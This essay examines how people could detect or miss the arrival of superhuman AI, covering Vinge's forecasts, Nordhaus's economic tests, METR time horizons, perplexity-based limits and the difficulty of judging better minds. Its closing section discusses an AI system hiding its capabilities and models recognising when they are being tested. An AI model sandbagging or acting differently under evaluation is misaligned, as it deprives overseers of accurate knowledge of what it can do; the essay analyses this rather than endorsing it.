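In 1993 Vinge wrote that if there was to be no singularity, the main symptom would be hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s. Something similar happened in about 2005, when heat stopped the clock speeds of ordinary processors from rising. But manufacturers got round this by putting more processors on each chip.

Total computing power kept growing. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reported that the fastest supercomputer in 2016 performed 93 million billion operations a second, and that the top speed had grown by 82 per cent a year since 2007. At that rate, a machine would have reached a billion billion operations a second in about four years. It took six years for an officially ranked machine to reach that speed, so growth slowed but did not come close to levelling off.

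Vinge added in 2005 and 2007 that even in the failure scenario, simple hardware that repeats the same element many times, such as memory, would keep improving for a while. Anyone who took such improvement as a warning sign of failure would have been misled, because neural networks turned out to need hardware of this kind. The graphics chips that made modern AI possible are large arrays of fairly simple, repeated units.

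The 2007 talk has the longest list of symptoms, most of them about software. Writing software would remain a job for software engineers. Projects meant to exploit better hardware would fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money could disguise the failure. Demand for advanced hardware would then fall because nobody could use it properly, and Moore's law would fail even without a physical barrier.

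There have been spectacular software failures. In 2011 the British government announced that it was dismantling a national programme for health-service computing that had cost billions of pounds, and in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But such failures would occur in any world with a lot of software. A fall in demand for hardware would be a more telling symptom, but demand has risen, and AI companies have been buying advanced chips about as fast as factories could make them. Programming is also no longer limited to programmers.

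The Age of Failed Dreams has not arrived. This is good evidence against that kind of failure, but much weaker evidence about when the threshold might come, since continued progress is compatible with both 2028 and 2060.

### The window from 2005 to 2030

Vinge did give dates for the singularity itself. In 1993 he expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, and a forecast of "thirty years from now" has no fixed deadline if people keep repeating it. Vinge therefore gave calendar years, saying he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 2010, when friends were asking whether things were on schedule, he kept the same dates.

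About four of the window's 26 years remain. Suppose someone in 1993 had given a 90 per cent chance to the event happening within the window, spread evenly over its years, and a 10 per cent chance to it happening later or never. After 22 years of the window without the event, the remaining years have a weight of 0.9 × 4/26, or 0.138, against 0.10 for later or never. On these assumptions, the chance that it happens by the end of 2030 has fallen from 90 to 58 per cent, so it is still more likely than not.

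That calculation is based only on how much time has passed. AI has also advanced since 1993, and someone who considers this may end up well above or below 58 per cent, depending on which of the measures below they trust.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, looked in national statistics for signs that a singularity was near, by which he meant the point at which economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. He published the work in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* (Nordhaus 2021), but the tests and results were already in his draft of January 2017, which used American data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2015.

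In his model, firms produce output from labour, which is scarce, and from information capital, such as computers and software, which keeps getting better. The growth of output is

α × (growth of effective capital) + (1 − α) × (growth of labour)

where α measures how strongly output responds to capital. In a competitive market, α equals capital's share of national income. Everything turns on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with the other as their relative cost changes. If it is below 1, scarce labour becomes the bottleneck, α falls towards zero, and better computers eventually make no difference to growth. If it is above 1, firms shift towards the cheaper input and α rises towards 1. Information capital is then producing more information capital, and growth accelerates without limit.

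Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 between capital and labour, and capital that improved by 10 per cent a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. Labour received only a tiny share of output, but output had grown so much that wages rose too, by 200 per cent a year in year 80.

His six tests ask whether a real economy is moving in that direction:

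| Test | Result | What the American data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1? | Ambiguous | It was close to 1 and might have been on either side |
| Is productivity growth rising? | Negative | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Positive | It had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
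| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | Negative | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Is information capital a growing share of all capital? | Positive | It was, though the share of computers and related equipment had lately fallen |
| Are statisticians missing a productivity boom? | Negative | Industries that use information technology showed no broad unexplained gains |

He also tested whether consumers were moving their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. They were moving it very slightly the other way, which slowed growth by perhaps 0.1 per cent a year. Extrapolating the two positive tests put the economic singularity about a century away.

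The later figures have changed less than one might expect. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that labour productivity grew by a little over 2 per cent a year between late 2019 and late 2025. That is up from about 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle, but only back to roughly the average since the 1940s. The bureau put labour's share of income in the non-farm business sector at 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947, leaving 46.2 per cent for capital and everything else. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share reaches about 80 per cent. At the rate of increase he used, 0.47 points a year, the share would reach that level in another 72 years, almost exactly when he projected.

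Investment has changed more. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software, which made up about 4 per cent of the American economy, accounted for 92 per cent of its growth in the first half of 2025. This overstates their contribution to domestic growth, because the country imports much of the equipment. But it suggests that the recent fall in the share of computers, which counted against the fifth test, has reversed.

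By the arithmetic above, the negative results count very little against a nearby threshold. The productivity figures for 2014 would look the same whether or not superhuman intelligence arrives in 2030. The tests can detect an economy that is gradually substituting computers for workers, but in Vinge's account the great economic change comes after superhuman minds exist. Nordhaus's model doesn't require such minds. Robin Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth in it accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, and Hanson's own model of cheap machine workers needs no superhuman mind either.

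### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress towards general AI is the time horizon that METR, which assessed the acceleration at Anthropic, began publishing in March 2025. Like AISI's measure for cybersecurity, it gives the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete, in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times. Statisticians would call the next step a logistic fit, which amounts to finding the curve

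chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

that best matches the results. Here *t* is the human time for the task and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The horizon for 80 per cent reliability is much shorter. If *k* is 0.8, a system with a 40-hour horizon succeeds four times in five only on tasks of up to about seven hours.

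People often misread time horizons. An AI agent with a two-hour horizon is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it can do, so it doesn't work for two hours. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

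The horizon has grown so fast that METR ran short of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, enlarged the set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's post from early 2026, describes an earlier median forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the first weeks of the year, at about 12 hours, half that median.

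In November METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The forecaster's one-in-five case has more or less come true. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because having enough experts spend weeks on each one would be very expensive.

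*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

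In the other check, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart does not show that ability is growing steadily, because equal distances on the chart do not represent equal gains in ability.

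### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR's original tasks are also cleaner than most work. They come with full instructions, a computer can score them, and the people who set the human times know no more about the project than a new hire would. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, compared forecasts that extend METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. Naam found that, at 80 per cent reliability, the forecasts overstated the real horizon 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. Faisal gives the real horizons as about 16 minutes and nine minutes.

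A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so if performance on ordinary work were growing as fast as performance on METR's tasks, it would be only 18 months behind. But Naam found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts, so the gap has been widening.

Some critics replied that part of the gap comes from impossible tasks, which could matter a lot when the required success rate is high. If 15 per cent of the tasks that employees hand over can't be done, perhaps because the instructions are wrong, an agent has to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Its measured horizon would then be very short however capable it was. This objection weakens the comparison, but impossible tasks can't easily explain why the gap grew, unless employees also started handing over more of them.

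Other evidence agrees with Naam's. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though: a year earlier every model's test designs were "clearly below the bar", while Faisal reports that the best from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar".

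AI companies train their models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds and so requires a way to check its work. Checking is easy when a computer can run the code or verify the proof. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

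### The perplexity yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. To measure ability, they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

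A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each next word or fragment of a word). If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model assigns four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

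Perplexity has some advantages as a yardstick. It changes smoothly, without the jumps that all-or-nothing scoring produces, and it covers whatever people write about. Developers can also forecast it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the logarithm of perplexity falls by about 11 per cent each time the computing power for training rises tenfold. A company could therefore estimate before a training run whether the new model would pass a limit.

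Kaplan, now at Anthropic, replied to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026. He released Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The first and third are closely connected. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at finishing long tasks without making it any better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore put its computing power into reinforcement learning and keep building more capable agents without breaking the rules. Gaming is a problem because the companies control the thing being measured. A score depends on which text the testers choose and on how the model divides words into fragments,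 and a company could presumably train a model to predict certain kinds of text badly without making it less useful.

It is also hard to decide where to put human ability on the perplexity scale. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that people were consistently worse at the task than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI had passed people before ChatGPT existed. Perplexity can still rank models against one another, but a limit on how far AI may exceed people needs a human baseline, and human performance at next-token prediction is far too weak to be a useful one.

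### Can either measure find the threshold?

Under Vinge's 2007 definition, a system crosses the threshold only when it surpasses human ability in every intellectual and creative dimension. Improvements in its best abilities cannot make up for a dimension in which it doesn't surpass humans.

Existing measures mostly track something other than how near the threshold is. A time horizon samples tasks in a few fields, mainly the ones where AI is strongest. Perplexity averages over every word in a body of text, and an average can improve while a system gets further from the threshold. For example, a system that scores 0.9 in all of ten dimensions is nearer the threshold than one that scores 100 in mathematics and 0.5 in the other nine, although the second system's average is about 10.

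Even a sensible index hides differences between a model's abilities. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, and GPT-6 Astra led that index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. But Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led because of its mathematics and trailed in software by 164 to 167. Both models excel in these two subjects, and the comparison doesn't cover judgment, humour or the ability to write a good novel.

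The time horizon has its own problem near the threshold, because it measures tasks by how long they take people. When people can't do a task, there is no human time to record. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 without proving it, so the proof that AI produced in November 2026 can't be placed on METR's scale.

The threshold is easier to work with if it is defined only by whether unaided human thought still sets the pace of progress. METR's test-design task is relevant to this definition because people still decide what to measure next in research. One sign would be models' test designs going from "borderline" to routinely better than the staff's own, along with the same improvement in choosing research directions. This would be several times more likely if the threshold were near than if it were not. There are few such tasks so far, and each needs an expert to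 interpret the results. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

### Alarms and forecasts

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that waiting for a decisive sign was a mistake, because none would come. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* opens with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. When students were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. When two actors sat with them and ignored it, only 10 per cent did.

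Yudkowsky's explanation was that people look at one another to see whether a reaction is acceptable, and everyone else looks calm. A fire alarm solves this problem because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. It does this even though it is rather weak evidence of fire, since most alarms are drills or faults. He thought AI had no equivalent. After each advance, he expected, a respectable person could still say general AI was decades away, and would keep saying so until the end or very near it.

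Yudkowsky added that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939, three years before his reactor ran, Enrico Fermi put the chance of achieving a chain reaction at about 10 per cent. The examples are good, but Yudkowsky chose them because the pessimists were wrong. Many more inventors have expected to succeed within two years and never did.

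Alarm about AI did become socially acceptable, so he was wrong, or at least too gloomy, on that point. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No agreed event had set this off, though the release of ChatGPT six months earlier probably came closest.

On timing, his argument has held up better. In November 2026 two writers compared new data with AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that events were several months ahead of the scenario. Twelve days later Naam calculated that the scenario overstated the length of the tasks AI could reliably do inside OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 100. Mowshowitz was looking at the pace of research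 and Naam at reliability on ordinary tasks, and there was no clear signal of which mattered more.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked AI forecasts for the previous 18 months against what happened. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

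Todd's results don't justify moving every forecast date earlier. They concern revenue and mathematics scores, which people can count, and mathematics is where AI has improved fastest. Naam's comparison shows that forecasters overestimated AI progress on ordinary work. Someone who corrected every forecast upwards because of Todd's results would have predicted FrontierMath scores well but overestimated how long an agent can work reliably at Google.

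The leaders of AI companies did best in Todd's scoring and were only slightly too optimistic. They have inside knowledge, but they also have products to sell, and the record covers only 18 months.

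## How people could fail to notice

Forecasters who followed AI closely in 2026 underestimated its ability to do mathematics and overestimated its ability to do office work. People could similarly misjudge the threshold for superhuman intelligence, and still be arguing about when it will arrive when it already exists. Vinge called the extreme case an invisible singularity, though he doubted that a singularity could stay hidden. In a list of possible outcomes he wrote for an email discussion in 1998, he put a singularity that is "not recognizable" on the same line as no singularity. The two are much the same for planning purposes, because people can't respond to an event they don't know about.

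### One ability at a time

If AI passes people at chess, then at programming, then at proving theorems, each event has a rough date, but the point at which AI becomes superhuman in general may not. Under Vinge's 2007 definition, a system becomes superhuman only when it passes people at the last remaining ability, and that can take much longer than people would expect from the early victories.

Suppose there are *n* abilities, and each one that people still lead in has an even chance of falling to AI within any given year. The average wait for the last one is

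(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) / ln 2 years

With 20 abilities, AI surpasses humans at about half in the first year, but takes a little over five years on average to surpass them at all 20. If a judge instead divides human ability into 1,000 finer skills, the average wait is nearly 11 years, even though AI improves at the same rate. So the date of the threshold depends partly on how finely people divide up intelligence.

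The last human ability that machines match may be an unimpressive one. Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. In his 2012 talk, Vinge said he used to think that a robot able to clean "a bachelor's unprepped bathroom" would come very close to meeting the criteria for the singularity, and that he still more or less thought so. If the singularity requires that ability, a machine that directed every laboratory on Earth but couldn't clean a bathroom would not yet be enough.

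People would see a series of local surprises, and those who did the affected kind of work would notice each one first. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the models from the previous November had improved only incrementally, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", so that many much harder coding problems suddenly became manageable (Willison, 2026). Willison uses these tools constantly, yet he was describing the change about two months after it happened, and someone in an unrelated job, such as a plumber, would have had no reason to notice it.

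One way to judge whether an AI system's remaining weakness matters is to look at how much work it holds up. The weakness would hardly limit the system if hiring someone for a few hours a week could make up for it, but it would be serious if every research project still had to wait for a person to choose the next experiment. The second case is closer to what OpenAI's researchers described in 2026.

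### "That's cheating"

Vinge told his 2012 audience about engineer friends who had spent years on something that knowledgeable people said was impossible. When one of them succeeded, some of the doubters saw how the device worked and said, "Yeah, but that's cheating." Their argument that nobody could do it was sound, but it didn't apply to the inventor's method. Vinge advised keeping in mind the "irreducible outcome" one is looking for and asking whether the objection bears on it.

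People have long discounted AI's achievements. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that once a machine solves a problem, people stop seeing the solution as evidence of intelligence. Rodney Brooks made a similar complaint in 2002, that once people understand how a system works, they tend to call it just computation.

People who change the test for general intelligence after a machine passes it aren't always being unfair. Many people once assumed that playing chess well took general intelligence. Deep Blue refuted this, because it beat the world champion and could only play chess, so it was right to stop using chess as a test. Changing a test is a mistake only if the old one measured what people cared about, and that is often hard to know at the time.

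People can also set a standard that a machine could not meet however well it performed. In the early 1960s the critic Mortimer Taube argued that machines could not play chess any more than they could play football, because part of playing is seeing and enjoying the position as a human player does.

Vinge admitted to a lifelong prejudice against robots that work only in rooms prepared for them, such as rooms with sensors on the walls. He relaxed this standard because he came to think that people depend on a prepared environment too. He reasoned that they evolved alongside other living things for hundreds of millions of years and would manage badly without the cues those provide.

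The same argument applies to the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. R&D World reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on it with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. A sceptic could call the adapter cheating, and a defender could reply that human players also remember what they were just thinking.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, had expected that even an AI that solved these puzzles would need many more actions than a person to explore them. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it completed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the expectation was wrong for the leading models and calls the result "a material milestone". For people willing to commit themselves, the best protection against moving standards is to say beforehand what would be surprising and then report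 whether it happened, as ARC Prize did.

Daily life can look normal while standards move. The Turing test, which measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, was the most famous milestone in AI for about seventy years. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that the popular version of the test "went whooshing by" without much changing in the world, and that most people still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. It is probably true both that people can ignore a historic event and that passing for a person in conversation was never as important as they had supposed.

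### Judging a better mind

As a young writer, Vinge had trouble describing a superhuman mind. His story "Bookworm, Run!" was about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, and the obvious sequel was about the first amplified human. When he tried to write something like that, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Yudkowsky stated the difficulty more precisely and named it after Vinge. The entry *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with chess. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So its programmers, who were much weaker players, could not have predicted all its moves. But they knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to succeed. As a player gets stronger, a weaker observer becomes less able to predict its moves but more confident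 that it will win.

You can expect Deep Blue to beat you at chess without knowing which moves it will make, even though the result depends entirely on the moves. Suppose that in every position you give a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each of them 5 per cent. Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose badly. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that the move is better than you realised, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

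In an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compared this to being driven to the airport through a strange city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but confidently predicts the arrival, because they know where the driver wants to go and trust the driver to know the way. A passenger who didn't know the destination couldn't tell a clever shortcut from a wrong turn.

Chess has an agreed goal and a clear result, so superiority shows quickly. In the Elo rating system, a player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

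1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's, as in ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae*. A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or 91 per cent. If we ignore draws, each win is 1.8 times as likely for a player with that lead as for an equal. Five straight wins therefore raise the odds that the player is 400 points better, rather than equal, by a factor of about 20. The spectator needn't understand a single move.

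A small lead is much harder to see. A player who is 20 Elo points stronger has an expected score of 53 per cent, and it would take roughly 1,200 games without draws to distinguish that reliably from 50 per cent. Even perfectly accurate results may therefore not show when one player passes another, although they reveal a large lead quickly. Computers first beat a master in a single game in 1978, a grandmaster in 1988 and the world champion in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws, which is weak evidence that it was the better player. It became obvious that machines were stronger only when they later won by larger margins.

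Many subjects have no clear measure of performance. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. They don't know the physics it relies on, so they might not recognise it as a way to cool a hot room, even if someone told them about it beforehand. They could still feel the cold air once somebody had built one. With a plan for twenty years of research, or a theory of how to make AI safe, it may take a very long time before anyone can see whether it works.

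In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied one such case, the ability to tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely more often than by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent in cases where the researcher whose preference was being checked felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues traced 17 per cent of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal. More careful reading would not remove the 23 per cent they traced to different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique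 would work, or the 21 per cent they traced to different views about what makes research valuable.

The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model on the test, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. The other models did no better than chance, including some that were among the best at practical tasks. Sarah Wang reran the test in November on three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

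A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* allowed about ten minutes per proposal, which was too little for people or models to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals, which does average ten minutes each.

The test is good at showing that models are worse than experts, but it would be poor at showing that they were better. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently has the same chance *p* of choosing it. Two experts agree if they are both right or both wrong, which has a probability of

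*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

For this to equal 0.77, *p* has to be about 0.87. A perfect judge would then match the experts' labels 87 per cent of the time, because the other 13 per cent would be wrong. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by nine points, so the perfect judge would be hard to distinguish from a lucky human. If the experts shared a false belief, the perfect judge would score even lower, because it would lose a mark whenever that belief affected their choice. The selection of pairs also removes the close cases, where a better judge would help most.

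A model's low score could therefore mean that its judgement is better than the experts'. This is very unlikely for current models. Some of them changed the probability they gave to a proposal by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers reversed the order of the pair, and a judge that does this is unreliable whatever the right answer is. Consistency checks can expose a bad judge in any subject, but passing them doesn't show that a judge is better than anyone else.

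Other measures have similar problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the directions human researchers took, and found that the agents fell well short of human taste. They were better at identifying the subjects a field was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches researchers later pursued. But a proposal that matches no human paper might be a good idea that everyone has overlooked, so the study also had experts review such proposals without knowing their origin, which again made human judgement the standard.

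*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) instead measured taste by citations, which take time to accumulate and partly follow fashion. Its rough lower bound for superhuman taste was the score of a model that had read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often contain some hindsight. Mahajan and colleagues were confident that no leading model was superhuman, but less willing to say that the models were clearly worse than people.

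A laboratory could test a model's advice by letting the model choose half of the projects and staff choose the other half, then comparing the results in pairs. If the model's project turned out better 60 per cent of the time, the laboratory would need about 100 pairs to be fairly sure that this wasn't luck, and each project might last a year.

Mathematical results are easier to verify, because a proof checker can confirm a proof that no human reader has followed. Mathematicians can take years to evaluate a new result. Anthropic described how AI translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, and hoped that such translations would reduce this work. A person with no mathematical training can see whether a proof passed, though passing doesn't show that the theorem was worth proving.

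### Systems that outsiders have not seen

A company normally uses a model before selling it, so for a while only its staff know what the model can do. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that somebody at the company had told a model, described as "an unreleased research version of Claude", to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". The model failed, but it proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros covered by the hypothesis behave as predicted. The previous best was 41.6 per cent. Outsiders learned what the model could do only because Anthropic chose to publish the result.

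Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said in August 2026 that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. This was a reasonable reading of the published work. Three months later, in November, AI proved the hypothesis. In August, nobody outside the companies could have said how close their best unreleased systems were to a proof.

Delaying a model's release hides more when progress is faster. METR's time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026. At that rate, a company that kept a model to itself for six months would be using a system with a time horizon about three times that of the best model outsiders could test. Before 2024, when progress was slower, a six-month delay would have hidden much less.

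Outsiders would see what the company chose to tell them and things that are hard to hide, such as its purchases of chips and electricity. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for mandatory safety rules. Both statements were voluntary, and compulsory tests of models that companies use internally would expose a hidden advance more reliably. So might an employee who talked.

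The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought that most people could remain outside a singularity permanently. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea in 1998 and that 13 did, including Benford. He wrote that most of humanity would not take part, since "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". In the simplest equations, a frictionless swing pushed in time with its own motion would go higher without limit, but any friction keeps the height finite. Benford expected glitches and failures of power or support to limit a runaway singularity in the same way. If a small group did get beyond view, he thought, the bulk of humanity would "barely be aware anyway".

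Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity: remarks on Benford's comments*, questioned the argument about friction, since a superintelligence might get round the obstacles and other people might follow once they were gone. But he concluded from it that the transition could have very different timescales for an individual and a large group, and that each needs its own argument. A few hundred people might go through a singularity in a month while everyone else took fifty years.

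Benford also thought that the group would still depend on everyone else for physical necessities. If so, other people would at least notice its orders and electricity bills. Vinge disagreed in his reply, because he expected the "transcendent critters" to have their own infrastructure before long. They could then stop trading with the rest of humanity, but they would have to build the infrastructure first, and other people would be likely to notice the construction of something like a power station.

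### A mind with people in it

The superhuman system might also be a group that includes the people looking for it. In 2012 Vinge thought there was a good chance that humanity plus the internet would be the first superhuman intelligence. He joked that there were already "seven billion machines that can pass the Turing Test", and said the hundreds of millions of people taking part online formed an intellectual institution that outdid every earlier one. He had expected in 1998 that the takeoff in this scenario would be very gentle, and his 2005 slides connect the scenario with Gregory Stock's book *Metaman*.

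A member of such a group would see only their own part. They might answer a question, correct a page, buy a share or approve code written by an AI agent, each for an ordinary reason. A neuron is in a similar position, though people, unlike neurons, can read about the whole. To its members, the group's thinking would look like a good decade for science or a well-run market. Problems would be solved faster than before, and it would be hard to say who had solved them.

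Intelligence amplification could be just as hard to notice. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that interfaces might become so intimate that their users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". The users might not see themselves that way, because someone who gets answers from a machine as quickly as from their own memory may simply feel well informed. Vinge warned in 1998 that this route could take people by surprise, since it might come out of research that seemed to have nothing to do with them.

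One way to detect a superhuman group is to enter it in a contest as a single competitor. Vinge had long wanted chess tournaments open to any combination of people and computers, and in 2012 he was pleased to report that they existed. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won such a tournament against a field that included grandmasters with computers. Nobody would have guessed from the amateurs' own ratings that the combination was so strong. Another way is to disconnect the members and measure how much worse they do alone.

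These tests can show that a group outperforms its members, but not that it is one mind or that it recently became one. Vinge recalled that when he was on the 1982 panel, an audience member said this kind of singularity had already happened, centuries ago.

### Concealment by the system

A system might also hide what it can do. To do this, it would need to know roughly what people were looking for and have a reason to want them to underestimate it. Its low score would look the same as that of a less capable system doing its best. OpenAI's researchers have found signs that models can tell when someone is testing them, and the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that, partly for this reason, observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

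Testers can also underestimate a model that isn't hiding anything, so a low score alone is not evidence of concealment. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, scored about 30 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup than with the one adapted for OpenAI's models.

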